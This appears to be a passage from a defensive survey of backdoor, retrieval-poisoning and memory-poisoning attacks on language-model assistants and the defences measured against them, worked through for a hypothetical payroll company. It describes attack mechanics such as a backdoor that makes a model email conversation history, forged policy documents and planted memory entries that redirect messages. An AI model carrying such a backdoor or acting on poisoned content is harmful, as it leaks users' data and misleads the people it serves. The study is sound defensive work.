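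It is also easy to suppress the wrong parts of a model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to look for features active only when the trigger was present. Many of these features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language.

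In one set of runs, the best feature for each language identified its trigger equally well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.946. Disabling the candidate features reduced switching to French by up to 38 percentage points, but switching to German by only 2. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to, gave the most control. Antoun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disrupting the whole pathway weakened the backdoor but damaged normal abilities, because the trigger uses language-processing components that the model needs anyway. DeCNIP may do better because it damps neurons in all layers at once. A defender still has to measure the behaviour again after the edit, because finding neurons that react to the trigger doesn't prove that they cause the behaviour.

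### Unlearning and merging

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) found that making a backdoored model unlearn newly taught material also removed the backdoor. They trained the model on general trivia and an extra set of science questions, then made it unlearn the science questions while they continued training it on the trivia.

For the unlearning, they recorded the model's representation of the science questions, *h*(start), and trained the model to reverse its direction. The quantity they minimised was

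1 − cos(*h*(now), −*h*(start)),

which starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points the opposite way. On three models, attack success fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two percentage points. Perplexity on a set of children's stories rose by 11% to 25%, so the models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A more common way of unlearning, which trains the model to get the science questions wrong, removed nearly as much of the backdoor but raised perplexity by 67% to 95%.

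The repair itself requires no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, so it would suit a company that only suspects a backdoor. But it's unclear why it works. The model trains on clean trivia throughout, and Rachapudi and colleagues didn't compare their method with plain fine-tuning on the same trivia, so the forgetting may contribute less than it seems to. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the method, and their text and results table give different sizes for two of the three models. These results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

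Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, dilutes the backdoor. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on a small set of clean data, about 10% of the training set, and merges it with the suspect model. If *φ* is the angle between the two sets of weights and *t* controls how much the clean model contributes, the merged weights are

*θ*(merged) = [sin((1 − *t*)*φ*) / sin *φ*] *θ*(suspect) + [sin(*tφ*) / sin *φ*] *θ*(clean).

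When the merged model is in use, software also picks keywords from each question and adds their dictionary definitions to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Most of the protection comes from the merging. In a Llama-2 model that sorted messages by emotion, merging alone reduced the success rate of the attack with several trigger words from 100% to 12.9%. The definitions alone reduced it only to 98.2%, but both together reduced it to 3.1%.

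Lethe brought attack success below 7% in every classification test. It was less effective in conversation. On a DeepSeek-R1 model, it cut an attack's success rate from 75% to 16%. Accuracy on clean inputs rarely fell by more than three percentage points and often rose, but in one chat test it fell from 93% to 79%. The backdoor in that model had worked only 5% of the time, so Lethe may have done more harm than the attack.

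Lethe is the only one of these three methods with a published test against an attacker who knew the defence. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered the backdoored model in advance to cancel out the merge. On three of the five models they tested (GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1), the ordinary attack succeeded 1.2% to 3.6% of the time after repair and the adapted one 10.6% to 15.3%, compared with 96% to 100% without a defence. However, they tried only one adapted attack on one task, and a determined attacker would try others.

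The payroll company would have little use for Lethe. Lethe requires a clean original model and some clean tickets, and a company that has both can usually just retrain. Merging makes more sense when an outside firm has done expensive fine-tuning that the company can't repeat. Merging also wouldn't help if the backdoor came with the downloaded model, since a fresh copy of that model would contain it too.

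### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer can also limit in advance how much damage any single document can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into *k* parts and train a separate classifier on each. A hash of a document's content determines which part it belongs to, so an attacker who adds documents can't change where the others go. The finished system returns the answer that gets the most votes from the classifiers.

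Adding or removing one document changes only one part of the data, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the answer is certain to survive

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) / 2⌋

added or removed documents, where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula subtracts 1 in case a tie would go to the runner-up.

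Suppose 1,000 models vote on the category of a message. If 620 vote for "billing question", 300 for a second category and 80 for something else, 159 poisoned documents can't change the answer. Even if each one moved a vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner would still lead by 461 to 459. An altered document counts as a removal plus an addition, so the guarantee covers only 79 altered documents.

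This protection works without detecting the poison or guessing the attacker's method. It also covers backdoors, because the system counts the votes on the message as received, including any trigger. How much poison it can tolerate depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, whose small colour pictures are harder to classify, the same guarantee held against only nine.

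*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by reusing each example in several overlapping parts. There may be little more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is correct, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when each model is trained in the most data-efficient way.

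Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one, because each can be smaller. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 narrow image classifiers in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide classifier on all the data. But the 16 models took up to 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 15. Each part of the training data must also be large enough for a model to learn the task, which limits how many parts a developer can use.

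That limit rules the method out for pretraining large language models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those into 1,000 parts would leave 260 million tokens per part. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each part could train a model with 13 million parameters, far too small to be a useful assistant. Voting also works best when the list of possible answers is short. A thousand assistants would almost never write the same reply, and if they voted on each token instead, all of them would have to run for every token.

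The payroll company could still use a vote for a smaller job, such as a classifier that sends tickets to the right team. With 5,000 tickets, it might train 50 models on about 100 tickets each. A vote of 40 to 8 would hold against 15 poisoned tickets, which isn't many if one customer can submit hundreds. Dividing the tickets among the models by customer account would be better, because each account could then change only one vote, however many tickets it submitted. An attacker would then need at least 16 accounts to change the result.

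### Limits that hold while the backdoor remains

A language model can't send an email by itself. It writes a request, and other software carries it out. In a *MetaBackdoor* test, a backdoor activated once a conversation grew long enough, without anyone entering a special phrase. In 24 of 32 conversations of at least 700 tokens, the model wrote a request to email the conversation history to someone. Whether such a request does harm depends on the software that receives it, which the company controls even if it can't repair the model.

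The first limit is to give the assistant fewer tools. An assistant that drafts support replies needs access to the help articles and the record of the customer it is answering, but not to every mailbox or the whole payroll database. The company has to enforce this outside the model, for example by giving the assistant's account no access to other customers' records. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because a backdoored model may not follow it when the trigger appears.

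A person should approve each action that the company can't undo, such as sending a file or changing an employee's bank details. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* argues that this delay does less harm than a leak. The approver needs to see the real recipient and the full contents, since a summary from the suspect model could be misleading. Approval should also be reserved for a small number of serious actions, because someone who has to approve 200 routine requests a day will soon stop reading them.

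The company can also block outbound connections except to a short list of addresses. That would have stopped Zhang and Pei's tampered models from sending user details to an outside server, and it would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's script. Blocked attempts are also useful evidence, because an assistant that suddenly tries to contact an unknown address may have a backdoor that no test has found. But blocking connections doesn't prevent leaks in the assistant's replies. An attacker who is a customer can enter the trigger and read the data in the reply, so the company still has to restrict which records the assistant can read.

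Finally, a second model can check the requests or replies of the first. It should come from a different developer, since another fine-tuned version of the same download could contain the same backdoor. If two models each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of containing a given backdoor, both would contain it one time in a million, but developers train on many of the same web pages, so the chances aren't fully independent. The first model's output could also contain text that triggers or misleads the second. For sensitive requests, the company could have the second model work from the customer's original question and records, without seeing the first model's answer, and send any disagreement to an employee. A trigger in the customer's question would still reach both models, so the second model should have no more access to tools and data than the first.

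## Protecting the documents an assistant retrieves

An assistant with few permissions and an untampered model can still give false answers if its document index contains false documents. An attacker who gets a document into the payroll company's index, through the wiki or a ticket attachment, must then get the assistant to retrieve it and the model to base its answer on it.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

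Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search software converts the question *Q* and each text *T* into embeddings and compares them:

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where *f* and *g* are the models that produce the embeddings. The *k* texts with the highest scores go to the language model. A poisoned text meets the retrieval condition if it is among those *k* texts. It meets the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer after reading that text alone, which makes the same answer more likely when the model reads it alongside others.

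Researchers who presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 attacked three public collections used to test question answering. Natural Questions has 2.7 million texts and HotpotQA 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from web pages. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five poisoned texts per question. The simulated attacker couldn't see the collection or query the search software or the language model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Before the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% correctly.

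Five texts make up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but they compete only with the few texts that address the same question. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

Two comparisons on Natural Questions show that both conditions matter. Texts that the search selected almost every time but that contained no false answer produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False texts that were not tailored to match the question filled about half the places in the search results and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the same kind of false text filled 99% of the places and always succeeded, so false texts can be enough even without tailoring.

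The main test favored the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and there were five poisoned ones to find, so nearly everything the model read was poisoned. When the system retrieved more than five, the extra texts were clean and the attack worked less often.

The generation condition also depends on the model. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested five models on the same 15 sets of passages, each with five harmless documents and two poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 cases with Llama 4 and in 7 with GPT-5.3, the most resistant of the five. In this small test, a better model made the attack less successful but did not prevent it.

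### More correct answers in the collection

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five standard collections and on two enlarged versions of each, which included extra texts with the correct answers. The table shows two of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering from five retrieved texts.

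| Collection | PoisonedRAG: attack success | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | CorruptRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Medium enlargement | 11% | 65% | 50% | 36% |
| Large enlargement | 3% | 89% | 20% | 74% |

Even before the enlargement, PoisonedRAG did worse here than in its original tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different language model. In the original collection, most questions retrieved only one correct text, which left four of the five places for poisoned texts. In the enlarged collections, several correct texts competed for those five places and gave the model more evidence for the right answer.

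Retrieving more texts from the original collection didn't help much because most of the additional ones were irrelevant. Raising *k*, the number of texts retrieved, from 5 to 20 therefore helps a company little unless its index contains more than one good answer to the question.

CorruptRAG held up better because its texts say that the correct answer is out of date and that the false one has replaced it, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-RAG*. A model misled by this can disregard four correct texts. On the large version of MS-MARCO, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time.

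For the payroll company, this means stating important facts such as the refund limit in several places, for example a help article, the staff handbook and the standard contract. It also means removing old versions, because a forged note announcing a new refund policy looks plausible when the index already contains three superseded ones. The assistant should take each document's date from the company's own records, because an attacker can write any date in the text. These measures take staff time but no extra computing.

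### Controlling what enters the index

The company decides what goes into its own index, so it can start by keeping customers' attachments out of the collection that holds its policies. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) goes further and requires a signature on every document, much as software firms verify code from suppliers. The company would then have the same kind of provenance records for its index as it keeps for its training tickets.

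Before indexing a document, the software strips out hidden text, hashes the rest and checks a signature that covers the hash, the source and the time. It rejects unsigned and forged documents. The search then ranks each remaining document *d* by

similarity(*q*, *d*) × *τ*(*d*)^*α*,

where *τ* is the trust placed in the source, from 1.0 for an authoritative one to 0.1 for an unknown one, and *α* determines how much trust counts. With *α* = 1, a text from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.09. An official text at trust level 0.8 with a similarity of only 0.6 scores 0.48.

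Because anyone with a valid key can sign a false document, RAGShield also compares each new document with those already in the index. It flags a new document if it covers the same subject as an authoritative one but doesn't closely match it, if no other document supports it, or if it differs greatly from the usual content on its topic.

Patil tested the system with 63 attack documents and 200 questions on a collection of only 500 passages. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. With signatures alone, the success rate was still 8% for insiders and 11% for insiders who adapted to the defence. The full system reduced the success rate to 0% for all five kinds of attacker. The comparisons with existing documents also reduced it to 0% without signatures, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the signatures add.

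The defense adds little computing time, about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. A collection of 100,000 documents would take ten extra minutes to index and need 37 megabytes of extra storage. Getting every author to sign would take more effort, which the experiment didn't measure because Patil simulated the signatures. Staff would also have to review flagged documents. A genuine policy revision is similar to the old policy without matching it, so the first comparison might flag many legitimate updates. Patil reports no false positives on 200 ordinary questions, but that doesn't show how many legitimate documents the system would delay.

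RAGShield also assumes that the collection is nearly clean to begin with. It stopped every attack when 2% of the existing documents were poisoned, but 5.7% of attacks succeeded when 5% were poisoned, and about 13% succeeded when 10% or more were.

Patil argues that if a share *p* of the documents has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate can be at most (1 − *p*) times what it was before. This bound is doubtful if the index still accepts unsigned documents from any source. PoisonedRAG needed five texts among millions, so an attacker who can add unsigned documents doesn't need the unsigned share to be large.

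An insider can bypass the system by editing existing documents. Patil replaced 20 documents with copies in which a single number had changed, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time because the comparisons applied only to new documents. To prevent this, the system can hash every approved document and require new approval whenever the hash changes. The payroll company's staff edit the wiki every day, so the company might require a second person's approval only for pages about money or bank details. Until someone approves an edit, the assistant would keep using the previous version.

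### Combining keyword and embedding search

An attacker can adjust a passage's wording until its embedding is very close to that of a chosen question. The result may read oddly and share few words with the question, so a keyword search might rank it low. Thornton combined embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword method that gives rare words more weight:

score = *α* × (embedding score) + (1 − *α*) × (keyword score),

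with both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question.

The attack in this study required two documents to appear together in the top five results. On a collection of 67,941 computer security posts, it succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts (38%) when the system used embeddings alone. It never succeeded with the combined search, whether *α* was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, though zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

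The combination worked less well when Thornton optimised the documents for both kinds of search. These documents appeared together in 20% to 44% of 25 attempts, depending on *α*. That test used a sample of 2,000 posts, which meant less competition for the top places, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%.

On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the combined search made no difference, and both poisoned documents appeared in all 25 attempts. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. But the assistant would keep reading them if nobody at the company was checking for them.

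Many search systems already combine keyword and embedding search to get better results, so this defence may add little overhead. It doesn't rely on an assumption about the number of poisoned passages, but it does rely on the attacker targeting only the embeddings. A fluent, false note about refunds will contain the word "refund", so keyword search gives little reason to reject it.

### Inspecting the retrieved passages

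The next chance to catch poisoned passages is after the search and before the model answers. RAGuard, described by Tan and colleagues, retrieves more passages than the model needs, then filters them by the perplexity of each fragment and by textual similarity. Scoring fragments separately prevents an attacker from hiding a short, strange string in a long, normal document. The method takes extra computing for every question, and it works only if the poisoned passages look different from clean ones and the larger set includes enough clean passages to replace them.

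Perplexity filters often miss fluent poisoned text in retrieved documents, much as they do in training data. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most of their poisoned texts would also reject a large share of clean ones. In the 2025 benchmark, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%. RAGuard scores text more finely, but Thornton reports that it has limited effect on technical collections, which probably resemble a software company's index more than Wikipedia does.

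*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a method that uses a reranker's activations to decide whether a set of passages contains poison and which ones are suspicious. A reranker is a model that reads the question and a passage together to judge how relevant the passage is. CEG-RAG then replaces the suspicious passages, keeping the number of passages the same.

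CEG-RAG detected poisoned sets with more than 85% recall and located poisoned passages with more than 88.4% recall, at what Moradi and colleagues call a very low false positive rate. It reduced attack success by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that had succeeded 97% of the time would still succeed about 11% of the time. The method sets no limit on the number of poisoned passages, but it can repair an answer only if clean replacements exist. It may add little delay in a system that already has a reranker. The results come from one poisoning attack on three public collections, and a detector trained to recognise one kind of poison may miss another.

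The best defence against PoisonedRAG in the 2025 benchmark was TrustRAG, which groups similar passages to find poison and also uses what the model already knows. It cut the attack's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. But Tan and colleagues point out that such methods are less effective when the model knows little about the subject. For example, a model has no independent knowledge of the payroll company's refund limit.

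The company can also watch how documents behave over many questions. For each document *d*, Thornton calculates

(retrievals for sensitive questions) / (retrievals for all questions).

A value near 1 means the document appears almost only when someone asks about a sensitive topic, such as changing bank details. The company's genuine instructions on bank details would also score near 1, so staff can use the value only to decide which documents to read first. Calculating it requires only a log of past searches and a list of sensitive topics.

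### Answering from each passage separately

Normally the model reads all the passages at once, so one persuasive passage can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. It is similar to the voting system that Levine and Feizi built from many small classifiers, except that a single model votes once for each passage.

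Suppose the search returns ten passages. Three are poisoned and give the same false answer, five clean ones give the right answer, and two clean ones don't address the question. The right answer wins the vote 5 to 3. If one more poisoned passage replaces one of the five, the vote is tied at 4 to 4. If two do, the right answer loses 3 to 5.

Poisoned texts can win a vote among the retrieved passages by outnumbering those that contain the answer, even if they make up less than half of the total. In the original Natural Questions collection, retrieval found only one correct text for most questions, so two poisoned texts would usually be enough. Voting gives much better protection in the enlarged collections.

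Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with poisoned passages in nearly all five places, so clean passages were rarely the majority. It still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%, though accuracy reached only 43%. The method is also slow because the model has to answer from each passage separately, which took 26 to 27 seconds per question in tests by Tan and colleagues. Answering from single passages also causes problems when the answer depends on two documents, such as a general refund rule and a separate list of exceptions.

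Tan and colleagues developed PRA-RAG to avoid these repeated answers. It works in four steps:

1. Retrieve eight texts and form all 56 possible groups of three.
2. Represent each group by joining the embeddings of its three texts.
3. Find the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all the groups.
4. Average the embeddings of that group's texts, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and have the model answer from the result.

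If most groups contain no poison, the centre should lie among clean groups. With *K* texts, *ε* of them poisoned, and groups of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One poisoned text among eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20, which isn't. With 12 texts the method can tolerate two poisoned ones, and with 16 it can tolerate three. For groups of three, the limit is always close to a fifth of the texts.

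In tests on six models and the same three collections, with a stated poisoning rate of 20%, PoisonedRAG succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. A fifth of eight texts is between one and two, so some of these tests may not have met the condition. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question. With Mistral-7B, it reduced the attack's success on HotpotQA to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but it answered only 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG, which limits its usefulness to customers.

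PRA-RAG's mathematical guarantee limits the angle by which poisoning can move the averaged embedding, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer. In the published tests under attack, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so in many of the tests the limit was loose enough for the poison to change the meaning completely. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence that the method works.

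### Retrieval from the open web

A company that lets its assistant search the web can't require signatures on the pages, and the results change from day to day. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, designed a defence for this situation. The model gives a short answer from each page, and a second model judges which answers support or contradict each other. The software then marks each page *i* as kept (*yᵢ* = 1) or dropped (*yᵢ* = 0), choosing the marks that minimise

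Σ [*yᵢFᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*)*Sᵢ*] + Σ *Mᵢⱼ*|*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|.

*Sᵢ* is high if the page agrees with the consensus and ranks well in the search. *Fᵢ* is high if the page contradicts pages central to the consensus. *Mᵢⱼ* measures how well two pages agree, so the last term penalizes keeping one and dropping the other.

RADAR also stores its previous answer and treats it as an extra page. If its earlier confidence in that answer was *π* and the new pages support it to a degree *L*, the answer's new weight is

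*πL* / [*πL* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *L*)].

With an earlier confidence of 0.8 and weak new support of 0.3, the weight falls to 0.63. A well-supported answer can therefore survive one day of bad search results, but not repeated contradiction. But a false answer, once stored, also carries some weight the next time.

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose correct answers changed over time, with 50 Google results for each date. When the poisoned page ranked first, the attack succeeded 53% of the time without a defence, 34% with RobustRAG and 18% with RADAR. RADAR also gave the most correct answers, 64% compared with 45% for RobustRAG. It needs only about a kilobyte of storage per question, but the model has to read and answer from up to 50 pages separately. RADAR doesn't assume a maximum number of poisoned pages, but it relies on consensus, so it could keep false pages if enough of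 them agreed and few reliable pages contradicted them.

The Pravda network could create that kind of false consensus. Its roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US organisation that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Since few people visit the sites, the organisation suggested that they might be meant for web crawlers and the AI models trained on the text they collect, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

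NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots in March 2025. The company asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, wording each query in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that treated the claim as true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of 450 answers and debunked it in about 48%. They linked directly to articles from the network in 56 answers, or 12%.

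Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when few reliable sources address the question (a data void), and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

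The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The shares of answers that pointed to such sites were fairly close, at 12% and 8%. The shares that repeated the network's claims differed much more, but NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to promote and made two-thirds of its questions leading or malicious, so its 33% doesn't estimate what ordinary users would see. The other study was small, so its low percentages are uncertain too. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a link, it may have learned the claim in training or read it on an unrelated site.

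Neither study can establish what the network's operators intend. A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who wanted chatbots to cite him would have a better chance on subjects that nobody else covers. The void explanation fits the 2025 benchmark, where the same attacks failed far more often when the collection held more correct answers. A more direct test would be to publish reliable articles on some of the claims but not others, and see whether chatbots stop citing the network only on the claims those articles cover.

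The payroll company can act without determining intent. Its assistant is most likely to encounter a data void on a narrow subject, such as a new local payroll tax that only a few websites have covered. The company could restrict the assistant's tax searches to official government sites and have it refer the customer to an employee when those sites don't contain an answer.

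## Protecting what an assistant remembers between sessions

Some months after launch, the payroll company gives its assistant a memory so that it can use what it learned in earlier sessions. In a typical design, software turns each finished session into one or more stored entries. When the next session starts, the software searches for entries that match the request and adds them to the model's input. An entry may contain a fact, such as a customer's pay dates, or an account of how an earlier task went. It may also contain a procedure, which is a list of steps to repeat for similar tasks. A poisoned procedure can do the most damage because the assistant carries it out.

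Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways an entry gets into memory:

- Somebody tells the assistant to remember something, and it stores exactly that.
- A standing instruction tells the model to keep anything useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
- A conversation grows too long or ends, and the model summarises it.
- The model notices that it has completed a new kind of task and saves the steps as a procedure.

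In all but the first of these, the model decides what to store and how to word it. In a document index, by contrast, a person or a filing process adds each file, and the text stays as written. Models rewrite freely even when nobody is attacking them. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, and a model then wrote a note for later. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark as a lasting trait of the user, but the trait clearly changed later answers in only one of the five models.

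A bad entry can also affect tasks unrelated to its origin. A false document about refunds mostly matters when someone asks about refunds, but the assistant may recall a stored preference during almost any task. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted poison aimed at one kind of work, such as banking, and tested agents on others, such as travel booking. In four of the five memory systems tested, the agents sometimes followed the attacker's instruction in these other kinds of work, though less often than in the targeted kind.

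### Microsoft's findings of February 2026

The best evidence that anyone outside research tries to plant memories comes from Microsoft (2026), which found 50 promotional prompts in 60 days of links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which open the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Free tools for making these buttons are easy to find.

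An assistant that carefully separates its user's instructions from text written by strangers may still follow a malicious prompt that arrives as if the user had typed it.

These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or how many recommendations changed. It does show a demonstration in which an assistant's memory came to list a fictional website as a trusted source. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says memory poisoning is still demonstrated mainly by researchers, though he seems not to be counting attempts by marketing departments.

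A company can look for such links in its own email and chat logs. Microsoft suggests searching for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", then checking who clicked. A click doesn't prove that the assistant stored anything, so someone still has to look at the user's saved memories.

### What controlled experiments show

Success rates in published experiments depend heavily on what the attacker can do. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, requires the most access. As Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, the attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory, and the records take effect when a query contains a trigger. An attacker who could do this to the payroll company would already have broken into its database.

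Dong and colleagues removed this requirement in their attack, MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user. The attacker asks the agent questions that include a false claim, such as that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software stores that reasoning as an example of how to handle such questions. When someone else asks about the patient, the agent finds the example and looks up the wrong person. Across three agents, the attack got its records stored 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

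MINJA works only if all users share one memory. If the payroll company keeps a separate memory for each customer, the attacker must first take over the victim's account.

An outsider can poison an assistant's memory by sending an email or calendar invitation. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on simulated office assistants, using 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models. One email gave a false new address for a colleague, so that the assistant would later send that colleague's messages to the attacker. The assistants stored about 98% of the poisoned content and acted on it about 60% of the time.

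| Study | What the attacker can do | Poison stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Question an agent whose memory all users share | 98% | 77% of test queries |
| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or calendar invitation | 98% | 60% of test requests |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw agent | Write text that the agent reads | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES agent | Write text that the agent reads | 67% | 65% of stored entries |
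| Yang and colleagues, five memory systems | Add text to one tool result | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of all later tasks |

The last column has a different denominator in almost every row. For example, Torres and colleagues tested a request the attacker had targeted, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many for which the poison was irrelevant.

The two agents in the table used the same model, so the large gap between them comes from how they handle memory. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results shows that about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw were both stored and later effective, compared with about 43% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES storing things more readily and loading its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model decides to. The payroll company can copy OpenClaw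 in both respects, but its assistant may then sometimes fail to remember something useful.

Memories that already contain correct information are harder to poison. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six ordinary entries in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The experiment was small and used only one pair of patients. The team describes 50 variants of the attack, but 6.67% of 50 is not a whole number, so it's unclear how many runs the figures cover.

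Yang and colleagues found the same tendency on a larger scale. After they filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the poison affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. A low rate per task can still add up, and in the worst-affected system the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the test runs. The payroll company should be strictest about new entries in the first weeks, while the memory is nearly empty.

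### Deciding what to store

The assistant could ask the user before it saves anything. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that Forcepoint, a security firm, recommends recording each entry's source, type and risk score, and whether the user confirmed it. This advice has no measured success rate behind it. Confirmation ought to work well against the summary buttons, because someone who wanted a summary would be surprised by a request to remember a company. It would work badly if the question appeared ten times a day. The assistant could ask only about preferences, standing instructions, and contact or payment details, and save the rest silently.

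Automatic filters made for prompt injection do poorly in tests because they look for commands, and a poisoned memory can be a plain statement. The best of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the poison that contained explicit instructions or similar signs, but only 42.5% of the poison that read like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections. It flagged 85% of their bluntly worded emails and 6% of the polite ones.

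They built a filter specifically for memory, called AM-Sentry, in three versions. In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on usefulness for future tasks (*u*), reliability (*r*), how clearly it comes from a known and trusted origin (*o*), and type (*t*), where a fact scores 0 and an instruction scores 1. The software stores the entry only if

0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6.

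An instruction in an email from an untrusted sender (*o* = 0.2) scores 0.8 on the second test, so the software rejects it. But a colleague's supposed new address from the same sender scores only 0.08 and passes easily, because contact information has a type score of 0.1. A false fact scores 0 whoever sent it. These low scores help explain why this version still admitted at least 70% of the poison with two of the four models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

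The strictest version checks whether an entry could redirect messages, leak information or permit unauthorised actions, and uses a second model to check whether the email manipulated the first. This version let through an average of 15% of the poison with three of the models, but 77% with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, which handled the long checklist poorly. A company that runs a small model to save money may therefore get little protection from such a filter. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter.

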